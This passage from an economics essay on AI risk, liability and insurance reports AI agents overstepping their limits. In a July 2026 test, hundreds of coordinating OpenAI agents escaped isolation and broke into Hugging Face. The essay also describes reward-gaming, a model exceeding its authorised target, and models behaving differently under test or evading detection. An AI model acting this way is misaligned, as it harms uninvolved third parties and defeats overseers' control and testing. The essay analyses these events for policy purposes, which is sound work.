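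Outsiders can also overestimate what a developer knows, since a company can have all the data about its model without having measured what matters. Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its size and framing and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately.

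Sol's tendency to exceed its instructions is an example of something merely untested. OpenAI built a test for this only after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The test measures whether a model facing a very difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. Customers were already using Sol when OpenAI published this figure in September. The test doesn't seem to have required the break-in to happen first, so OpenAI could presumably have run it before releasing Sol.

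GPT-6 Astra did the same in 0% of cases. This is good news if the behavior has really stopped, but METR wrote in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. So even after paying for a test, people may be unsure what its result means.

### The cryptography warnings of December 2026

In practice, unknown and withheld information often occur together. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The agencies had assessed the matter with the companies, but their statement did not name the affected systems (The Paypers,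 *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*).

So the companies and agencies know which systems are affected, but a bank deciding whether to replace its encryption this year probably doesn't. Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most cases of asymmetric information, because publishing the list might help attackers, but it still leaves businesses with less information for these decisions. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller (2026) found experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

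The new algorithms are called post-quantum cryptography because their designers intend them to resist future quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. The same week, Anthropic said it had discovered a method that quantum computers could use even against this kind of encryption, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. It added that the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, as Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports. A rule requiring Anthropic to publish everything it knows would help with the list of affected systems, but it wouldn't show which encryption methods the next models will weaken, because nobody can say, including the companies building them.

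### Nelson on ignorance that suits the industry

Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who once led the White House science office, argues that AI companies blur the line between what nobody can know and what they choose not to reveal. She calls this "algorithmic agnotology", borrowing the historian Robert Proctor's word for the strategic production of ignorance (Harvard, *The 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture*, 2026). She compares AI companies with the tobacco and fossil-fuel firms that sowed doubt about the harm their products did, according to Society + Technology at UW (2025). One method she lists is framing AI's limitations as mysterious when they are systemic (abstract, Tech Policy Lab, *Distinguished Lecture with Alondra Nelson*, 2025).

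If she is right, companies could abuse the argument that regulators should not intervene when ignorance is shared. A company could present the results of its own unpublished tests as something nobody knows, and then claim that a regulator has no more information than anyone else.

One way to test Nelson's argument is to give outsiders access and see whether the uncertainty disappears. METR's assessment of Anthropic comes fairly close to this, and the result was mixed. METR learned a lot that the public does not know, which supports Nelson. But its researchers were still very unsure about important questions, so the company was not simply pretending to be ignorant. The comparison with tobacco is also imperfect, because Anthropic let METR publish an alarming conclusion but withheld the supporting evidence, whereas a tobacco company would have wanted to suppress the conclusion.

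### Brunnermeier's asymmetric understanding

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, the economist Markus Brunnermeier (2026) describes a gap that would remain even if companies disclosed everything. He starts from two traders who disagree about the next change in interest rates because they have seen different data. Both know what a rise in rates is, so either could tell the other what he knows. He contrasts this with "asymmetric understanding", where one party acts on a picture of the world that the other cannot translate into her own concepts, even in principle.

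His main example is a 2016 match in the board game Go between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators thought the program's 37th move in the second game was a mistake. They knew the rules and could see the whole board, so they did not lack information, but they could not tell what the move was for.

In such a case the developer may be as uncertain as the regulator. OpenAI could hand over every file it has on a model, and officials might still not be able to predict what the model would do. But the uncertainty is not fully shared if an AI agent is one side of the deal. A trader who cannot interpret the agent on the other side is in a similar position to Akerlof's used-car buyer, and may decide not to trade. Brunnermeier proposes simpler rules and separate markets where humans can still trade if they can no longer understand the AI-driven ones.

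Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and thinks AI's advantages in finance will probably outweigh the risks. His own example also suggests that the gap can narrow, because people later came to see the value of the 37th move. People could understand Sol's cheating too. METR had access to the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem, and recognised the tricks. Brunnermeier argues that such text is just another output of the model and may not reflect the computation that produced its answer. He also points to experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they had cues that they were being tested. METR noticed that Sol reasoned about its test environment, and anyone who buys a test learns less from it if models behave differently when tested.

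### Why the market buys too few tests, and sometimes too many

Kenneth Arrow's 1962 essay on invention explains why markets produce too little information. Although information is expensive to produce, sharing it with one more reader costs nothing, so it is wasteful to keep a test result from anyone who could use it. But if everyone can read the result for free, nobody will pay for the test. Selling the result is also hard, because buyers can't tell what it is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to buy it.

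Suppose a test costs 25 and its result would be worth 10 to each of four firms. As with trials of coding tools, no firm will pay for the test alone, although the result is worth 40 in total. If all four split the cost, each pays 6.25 and gains 3.75. But each would rather get the result for nothing and let the other three pay 8.33 each, which would still leave those three better off. If two firms hold out, the other two would have to pay 12.50 each, which is more than the result is worth to them, so the test would not be run.

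AI makes this problem larger because many customers use copies of the same model. In the base example, a perfect test would be worth 24 per tool. If 1,000 tools fail independently, each needs its own test. But if they are copies of one program and all fail together, one test covers all 1,000 sales and is worth 24,000. No single customer has a reason to spend close to that much. The developer might, but it may be less keen on tests that could lose it customers.

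Zero Energy has the cost structure that Arrow described. AISI took five months to build the test, but a typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra then lasted about 15 hours and cost $168. People who had paid nothing towards the results also found them useful. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used them to warn businesses that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was out of date.

Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that people can also spend too much on information. Suppose a trader spends 5 to learn a test result the day before publication and makes 20 by trading the developer's shares. The people on the other side of those trades lose 20. Nobody builds a better product or avoids a bad one as a result, so society is 5 worse off. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so investors have a reason to pay for early news of its models' test results.

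Publishing information at the wrong time can also do harm. A buyer who has already installed the tool from the base example and can't remove it would pay up to 50 to be rid of a 10% chance of losing 300. An insurer could take on that risk at an expected cost of 30, for a gain of 20. If a test reveals whether the tool will do harm before they sign the policy, there is no risk left to insure and the gain disappears. The test is worth having only when somebody can still act on the result, for instance by not buying the tool.

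A government that wants to support testing therefore has to ask whether the result would change what people build, buy or protect. A test of whether a model can break into company networks clearly would change those decisions, but a contest among investors to predict next week's benchmark score would not.

### Who pays for outside evaluation

Governments fund some of this work, including AISI's, and charities fund some. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*. But companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens, the units of text they charge for. An evaluator that takes no fees can therefore still depend on AI companies for access to the models it tests.

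The terms of access also affect what the public learns. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR two versions of the model, along with its raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it did not change any conclusions as a result. It also says that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight.

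In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him, the news agency ANI reported. METR's assessment of Anthropic began before Amodei's promise, but it gives an idea of what such access can involve. It ran from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power, internal staff surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

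METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the public version. In return, METR could disclose that it contained redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement is better for the public than the one for Sol, because readers at least know that something is missing. Mowshowitz wrote in early December that OpenAI had announced it was allowing "at least some form of embedded evaluators".

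### Paying for tests without restricting products

In the example with four firms, a government could pay the 25 for the test itself, or collect 6.25 from each firm, and publish the result. If the firms pay, together they end up 15 better off. If the government pays, the firms gain the full 40 and taxpayers bear the 25. Either way, society gains 15, minus the cost of collecting the money, and nobody has to stop selling anything. The government only needs to judge whether the result is worth more than the test costs, which doesn't require knowing more about the product than the firms do. It can still misjudge this. If the result is worth 5 to each firm instead of 10, the test produces a net loss of 5.

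Public money helps most with questions that only need testing. It could have paid for the longer tasks that METR lacked in June, but it would not have settled whether Sol's cheating should count as success or failure. It also can't buy access that a company refuses to give. When a company withholds what it knows, disclosure is a more direct remedy, and some of it can be confidential, as with the encryption discoveries. OpenAI itself argues that governments should require AI companies to report signs that AI is speeding up AI research.

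Even when a test reveals a good reason to stop selling a product, a ban is not always necessary. Suppose a public test shows that the tool in the base example has a 30% chance of doing harm, not 10%. A buyer who bears the harm now expects to lose 90, so he will pay at most 10 for a tool that costs 40 to make, and sales stop without a ban. If the harm fell on somebody else, the buyer would still pay up to 100, and publishing the result would not stop the sale.

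## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and harm to outsiders

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, using a test called ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were not supposed to have internet access, and the company had reduced their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Most of the damage came from agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

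OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Many agents looked for ways to cheat on these tasks instead of giving up. They reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to look for clues about how ExploitGym's scoring worked. They had misunderstood the scoring, so the break-in could not have improved their results, and OpenAI gained nothing from it either.

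According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, along with credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The agents also reached five customer datasets, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese account of NBC's reporting. In the process, they used an account at another company, which OpenAI does not name, and an application belonging to a customer of the cloud provider Modal.

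Hugging Face therefore had to investigate an attack, replace credentials and check whether its customers' data was safe. OpenAI also had to rebuild some of its own systems after the agents attacked them, but it had chosen to run the test.

### What each company knew beforehand

Hugging Face did not know about the test. When it disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI, which did not know either, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents after a security alert on 19 July and made its role public on 21 July.

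But OpenAI had seen warning signs that Hugging Face had not. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an internal system failed, OpenAI found that someone had taken administrator control of it. The company shut the system down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, a day before the agents reached the internet again.

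OpenAI says that the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand its significance. It also says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed some of the signs and failed to act on them. The dates come from OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues did not check.

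The ignorance was only partly shared. Probably nobody foresaw an attack by hundreds of cooperating agents, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her post about it *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both may be right, since someone can expect agents to escape from a badly guarded test without expecting what they do next. Foreseeability matters a lot in law, but the economic case for intervening here doesn't depend on it.

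### Why the risk entered no price

One change to the base example shows why. The tool is still worth 100 and costs 40, but it now has a 10% chance of doing 900 of harm to outsiders and cannot hurt its user. A firm that builds it for its own use keeps the whole gain of 60, while outsiders lose 90 on average. The firm therefore benefits from going ahead, even though society as a whole loses 30 on average.

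When the harm fell on the buyer, a 10% chance of losing 300 cut the most he would pay from 100 to 70. When the harm falls on outsiders, the risk doesn't change what the firm pays or receives. The firm gains 60 if the chance of harm is 10%, and would still gain 60 if everybody knew the chance was 50%.

The result about shared ignorance doesn't apply here, because it holds only if the people who make a decision bear the expected harm from it, whatever they believe the odds to be. OpenAI was one of Hugging Face's customers, but the two companies had no agreement about the test. Hugging Face received nothing for the risk and had no chance to refuse it.

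The break-in does not by itself prove that OpenAI was wrong to run the test, just as a buyer's regret does not prove that a sale was a mistake. The defect already existed on 7 July, and would have existed even if the agents had stayed where they were supposed to. OpenAI would have lost some results by stopping the test on 27 June, but continuing it put other companies at risk too. The staff on call may well have thought that outsiders were in no danger. But nobody represented the outsiders in that decision, and OpenAI had no reason to expect that it would have to pay them for any harm.

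OpenAI had its own reasons to be careful, including its reputation and the safety of its network. But the strength of such reasons doesn't reliably match how much an outsider could lose, so they might lead a company to take too little care, or by luck about the right amount.

### Coase's reply, and victims who cannot bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that people can sometimes deal with such harm by bargaining. Suppose the firm has a legal right to go ahead and a single outsider faces the whole risk. The outsider would pay up to 90 to stop the project, and the firm would accept anything over 60. If they agree on 75, each is 15 better off. If instead the outsider has a right to forbid the project, the firm would have to pay at least 90 for permission but would gain only 60 from going ahead. The project stops in both cases, but the outsider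 has to pay to stop it only when the firm has the right to proceed.

Coase argued that the outcome depends on what it costs people to find each other, agree on terms and enforce them. When the same risk is spread over 900 companies, one of which will lose 900 if things go wrong, each company's expected loss is 0.10. Stopping the firm is still worth 90 to them together, but no company will spend time negotiating over 0.10, and each would prefer the others to pay.

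In July, the outsiders were even less able to bargain. OpenAI would have needed to negotiate with every company its agents might reach, and it didn't know that they would reach any. Hugging Face had never heard of the test, so it could not have made an offer to stop it.

Coase also stressed that victims can take precautions. The agents found some credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. If a potential victim can prevent a break-in for 5 and the developer only for 25, it is cheaper for the victim to do it. A law that fully compensates even careless victims removes their reason to spend the 5. Courts can restore that reason by awarding careless victims less. But that doesn't excuse the developer from precautions that only it can take, such as isolating a test that nobody else knows about.

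### Making the firm pay afterwards

Under strict liability, which applies even to a careful firm, the firm in the example expects to pay 90 to gain 60, so it abandons the project. This is the right choice, and nobody in government had to estimate the chance of harm. The court can learn after the harm happens who caused it and how large it was. A regulator who wanted the same result from a tax would have to charge 90 in advance, and she would need to know the 10% chance of harm to calculate that amount.

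The firm still has to estimate the chance of harm, and it should go ahead only if its estimate is below about 6.7%, the point at which the expected harm equals the gain of 60. If it wrongly estimates 5%, it goes ahead and society loses, but a regulator who shared that estimate would also have let it go ahead.

Liability also gives the firm a reason to find out more. Suppose the 10% is an average, and the true chance is equally likely to be 2% or 18%. If a test could reveal which, a liable firm would go ahead at 2%, with an expected gain of 42 (60 less 18 in expected liability), and stop at 18%. It would pay up to 21 for that test, half of 42, because the two cases are equally likely. A firm that owes nothing to outsiders would pay nothing for the test, since it would go ahead in both cases.

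Under negligence, the more usual rule, a court has to work out how dangerous the situation looked beforehand and which precautions the firm should have taken. For the July break-in, it would have to decide whether a reasonable company would have stopped the test on 27 June. Under strict liability, it could skip that question.

### Claims against OpenAI since July

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Instead of suing, he asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and complete records of what the agents did, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026). The $100 million may differ from what the break-in cost his company.

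On 29 September, the public interest law group LASST sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Taken literally, that principle is close to strict liability. LASST wants the court to prevent further hacking by OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

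California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. His office's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Economists call a cost that a company imposes on outsiders an externality. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

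Bonta wants a judge to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Giving up profits is a weak deterrent if it happens only after an accident. In the example, the firm would keep its 60 nine times out of ten and lose it once, for an average gain of 54. The firm would go ahead, because it could never end up worse off than if it had stayed out.

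The Unfair Competition Law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Bonta says there were 80 known incidents. If each were one violation, the penalties would total at most $200,000, which would hardly affect OpenAI's decisions. A court might count many violations in one incident, but the maximum would still depend on how the court counted violations, not on the harm. The order to change practices could matter much more, but to write a good one, the judge would need to know which practices are dangerous. Strict liability for damages would have left that judgment to OpenAI.

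### Firms that cannot pay, or that nobody sues

Strict liability works only if the firm expects to pay for all the harm it does. The legal economist Steven Shavell studied what happens otherwise in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. If the firm in the example has assets of 300, a court can take no more than 300, however large the damage. It therefore expects to pay 30 instead of 90, and it goes ahead:

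| Chance of harm | Gain to society | Firm's gain, no liability | Firm's gain, full liability | Firm's gain, liable but with assets of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 42 | 60 | 42 | 54 |
| 10% | −30 | 60 | −30 | 30 |
| 18% | −102 | 60 | −102 | 6 |

With assets of 300, the firm will go ahead whenever the chance of harm is below 20%, although it should stop at 6.7%. At a 10% chance, it would need assets of only 600, rather than the full 900, to make the right choice, because the expected loss would then cancel the gain. But a large company could put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, if the courts let it.

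A judgment-proof firm also takes too little care. Suppose it could spend 25 on better isolation, which would cut the chance of harm from 10% to 2%. A firm that could pay for all the harm would buy the isolation and gain 17 (60 less 25 for isolation and 18 in expected damages). A firm with assets of 300 gains 29 with the isolation (60 less 25 and 6) and 30 without it (60 less 30), so it doesn't buy it.

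Negligence does better than strict liability here, as Shavell found. If a court would treat a lack of isolation as careless, a firm that pays for isolation owes nothing and gains 35, compared with 30 if it goes without. The firm then has a reason to take care even though it couldn't pay for the whole harm. But the court must know which precautions are worthwhile, which it doesn't need to know under strict liability.

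OpenAI could presumably have paid for the damage at Hugging Face. The judgment-proof problem becomes serious with larger accidents, such as an attack that shuts down hospitals or a power grid, where the damage could exceed the assets of almost any company. Compulsory insurance is one possible remedy, but it has its own difficulties.

Firms also escape liability when victims don't know whom to sue, or choose not to. If the firm has only a 50% chance of facing a claim, it expects to pay 45 and goes ahead, even if it could pay the full 900. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI found the connection and told it. SGGP reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but made only 27 of them public. Many of the others may have harmed nobody outside the company, but an outsider who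 was harmed might never find out. Courts could in theory double the damages to make up for a 50% chance of escape, but someone would again have to estimate that chance. A duty to report incidents would address the problem more directly.

### Weil, Ramakrishnan and the limits of tort law

American tort law, which covers claims for harm outside a contract, already applies to AI developers. In *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), a RAND report, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain that developers have a general duty to take reasonable care, both when testing a model and when selling it. A developer that falls behind the industry's best safety practices is more likely to lose in court. But they find a lot of uncertainty about how courts will apply the old rules to AI, and the answers may differ by state.

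Their account suggests a practical weakness in relying on negligence. If courts judge care partly by what other developers do, a company may avoid liability as long as the whole industry is equally careless. OpenAI's statement that every major lab faces this problem would be a poor defense under strict liability but might help under negligence. But a company that finds a better way to isolate its tests can raise the standard for all the others. OpenAI also says in its own technical report that the system-level guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the July activity as unsafe, so a court might easily identify a precaution that was missing.

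In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should go further and apply strict liability to the training and release of advanced AI, treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with explosives. He thinks negligence is too narrow because courts tend to ask whether a developer skipped a particular precaution, not whether it should have built or released the system at all. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable systems reliably safe, so a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk.

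Weil also proposes a way to deal with the judgment-proof problem. Some AI disasters could be too large for any company to pay for, or could leave no working courts to sue in, so he would add punitive damages (payments beyond compensation) in smaller cases where the developer's conduct also risked a disaster. The firm with assets of 300 leaves 600 of the 900 unpaid after a major accident. Suppose the carelessness that has a 10% chance of causing that accident has a 40% chance of causing a minor one instead. If the court adds 150 to the damages for each minor accident, the firm expects to pay another 60 (40% of 150). Together with the 30 it already expected to pay for a major accident, that makes 90, and the firm stays out.

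The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a case for this remedy, since the damage was limited and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". But the court has to know how much more likely the minor accident was than the major one. If it thinks the ratio is eight to one, it will add only 75, and the firm will just break even. Weil's version of strict liability for disasters therefore depends on an estimate of the odds that people know least about, while strict liability for small harms needs no such estimate.

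Strict liability can also stop worthwhile projects, because it makes a firm pay for harm to outsiders without paying it for benefits to them. Suppose the project in the example also gives outsiders 50 of benefit that the firm can't charge for. Society now gains 20 (60 less 90 plus 50), but a fully liable firm still loses 30 and doesn't go ahead. This is a concern with AI because its users may make discoveries that help people who never pay the developer. It also applies to ExploitGym, since outsiders benefit when a company learns how dangerous its model is before selling it. A developer that is liable for accidents during tests but not for harm after release might test less.

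The government could pay the firm a subsidy of 50 and keep it liable. The firm would then go ahead and still have a reason to prevent accidents. But governments would have to value the benefits, and companies would happily exaggerate them. Removing liability instead is a crude way to pay for benefits, because it gives the largest subsidy to the projects that do the most harm.

### Which instrument to use when nobody knows the odds

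Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and safety regulation: whether firms or regulators know more about the danger, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. The first is often a reason to prefer liability, because firms usually know their own business best. When firms and regulators share the uncertainty, neither has that advantage, and the choice depends more on the other three. Liability costs little to run when accidents are rare, because it requires no legal action until one happens. The case for rules that apply beforehand is stronger if a disaster could be too large for a firm to pay for, or if victims might never learn who harmed them.

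Such a rule doesn't always need an exact estimate. In the earlier example, isolation costs 25 and removes four fifths of the danger. If the chance of harm without isolation is between about 3.5% and 19%, the best policy is to require it and let the firm go ahead. Below that range, isolation costs more than the harm it prevents. Above it, the project isn't worth running even with isolation. A regulator who doesn't know whether the chance is 5% or 18% can still write a good rule about isolation, although she couldn't say whether to ban the project if isolation weren't possible.

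If a firm bore the full harm of 900 and could pay for it, the firm would buy the isolation to protect itself, and a regulator who knew no more than the firm did would have no reason to require it. The government has grounds to intervene because the harm falls on outsiders, whether or not the odds are known. Knowledge of the odds matters mainly for choosing between damages, a required precaution and a ban.

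## Insuring a danger nobody can price, from nuclear power to AI

Insurance can make liability effective even when a firm could not pay for a disaster itself. The insurer pays the victims, and the firm pays for the danger in advance through its premium. But the insurer has to set that premium, and it may know no more about the odds of a disaster than anyone else. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power in the 1950s.

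### What insurers would cover in 1957

Electricity companies and reactor makers were reluctant to enter a business in which one accident could ruin them. Insurers had no useful accident record and only a few reactors over which to spread the risk. Many of them formed a pool in which each took a share of every reactor's risk, but together they offered only $60 million of cover.

In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress added a federal guarantee of $500 million to the $60 million available from private insurance, and capped liability for an accident at the total, $560 million. Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues (2021) write in *The Price-Anderson Act*, a draft report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the law aimed to secure money for victims and remove a deterrent to private investment. In 1975, Congress began replacing the federal guarantee with a scheme in which reactor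 owners insure each other. By November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor, private funds exceeded $560 million and the guarantee had effectively ended for large reactors.

The scheme now has two layers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Each site must carry the maximum liability insurance available, currently $500 million. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the two layers provide up to $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a possible surcharge. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and victims can get more only if Congress approves it.

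Because owners pay into the second layer only after an accident, nobody has to estimate the odds beforehand or keep $15 billion in reserve. But the owner of the reactor that fails pays no more into this layer than any other owner, so it gives owners little reason to be careful. The risk of losing their own plant gives them a stronger reason. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the cleanup cost about $973 million, while insurers paid only about $71 million for public claims and legal expenses. An AI developer may not have the same incentive, because its model may still work after its agents damage another company.

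No American accident has used up the first layer, but that doesn't prove the cap was free. The Congressional Research Service puts the public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the damage at more than $200 billion. Fukushima involved three reactors, and the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. If the yearly chance of a $90 billion accident of this kind is 1 in 1,000, the uncovered part costs victims or taxpayers about $42 million a year on average. At 1 in 100,000, it costs about $420,000. So people who call the cap a large subsidy and people who call it trivial may disagree only about the odds of an accident.

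### AI exclusions and the $50 million policy

Insurers began covering AI's dangers without meaning to. They wrote most business policies before AI mattered much, so the policies neither include nor exclude the losses it causes, which insurers call "silent" cover. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of insured AI risk is covered this way, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) cites the same share from a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also says insurers have largely not priced the risk. AIUC has a commercial interest in AI cover, and some people in the industry call such warnings an overblown sales campaign.

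Insurers have started to remove the silent cover. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026. The National Law Review describes three of them, all for general liability policies:

| Form | What it excludes when generative AI causes it |
|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
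| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage from a firm's products or completed work |

Verisk is considering a further exclusion for AI agents. An insurer may file an exclusion with state regulators and never use it. *The coverage gap* lists AIG, WR Berkley and Great American among insurers that have filed exclusions, but AIG told the Journal that it adopts ISO's standard forms automatically.

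*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions. It found that some losses were explicitly insured, some were excluded, and some had "silent" cover, under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" that led to more disputes. Marsh speaks for the companies that buy cover, so its objection is unsurprising. But exclusions give firms more reason than silent cover does to use AI carefully. A firm with silent cover pays the same premium whether it uses AI carefully or recklessly, while a firm without cover would bear the loss itself.

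Companies can buy separate AI policies, but the coverage is small for the biggest developers. The highest limit that Hindustan Times mentions is $50 million, from the reinsurer Munich Re, for errors by AI models. The chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has already agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover.

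Anthropic's share prospectus warns more broadly that neither a single insurer nor, potentially, "the insurance industry in the aggregate" may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review. Companies list many possible misfortunes in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning would be weak evidence on its own, but the small limits on insurers' coverage support it.

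### Why insurers charge so much, or refuse

The tool in the base example has a 10% chance of doing its buyer 300 of harm, and the buyer would pay 50 to remove that risk. An insurer who knows the odds can cover it at an expected cost of 30. If he thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 20%, his expected cost is 3 or 60, which averages 31.5. An insurer who charges for the worse case will ask for 60, and the buyer will refuse. Economists call uncertainty about the probabilities themselves ambiguity. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers for *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (1993) and found that all of them wanted higher premiums when the odds were ambiguous.

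Such caution is not necessarily irrational. Ambiguity about one policy hardly matters to a large insurer, but if he has misjudged the odds on one policy, he has misjudged them on every similar policy. Here is what might happen if he sold 1,000 policies at a premium equal to his average expected cost:

| What the insurer faces | Premiums collected | Claims in a bad year | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
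| A known 10% chance, with tools failing independently | 30,000 | 36,000 | 6,000 |
| A chance of either 1% or 20%, with tools failing independently | 31,500 | 60,000 | 28,500 |
| A known 10% chance, with all tools failing together | 30,000 | 300,000 | 270,000 |

The bad year in the first row comes about once in fifty years. In the second row, there is a 50% chance that the odds are the bad ones, but the insurer would find out after a year, when he would have either about 10 claims or about 200. He could then set the next year's premium accordingly.

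Insurers may not be able to use last year's claims in this way for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that actuarial methods will have difficulty keeping up with such a fast-changing technology. Past cases also tend to involve different dangers from those that worry insurers most. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that most recorded AI incidents concerned misinformation and that lawsuits concentrated on intellectual property. These cases reveal little about the chance that an agent will shut down a hospital.

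The third row is a problem even for an insurer who knows the odds exactly. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* summarises a paper in which the reinsurance broker argues that many businesses rely on the same few AI models, so one flaw could cause losses across industries and countries at once. In *The coverage gap*, Aon's Kevin Kalinich says insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million to $500 million at one company, but not a mistake that hits many companies together.

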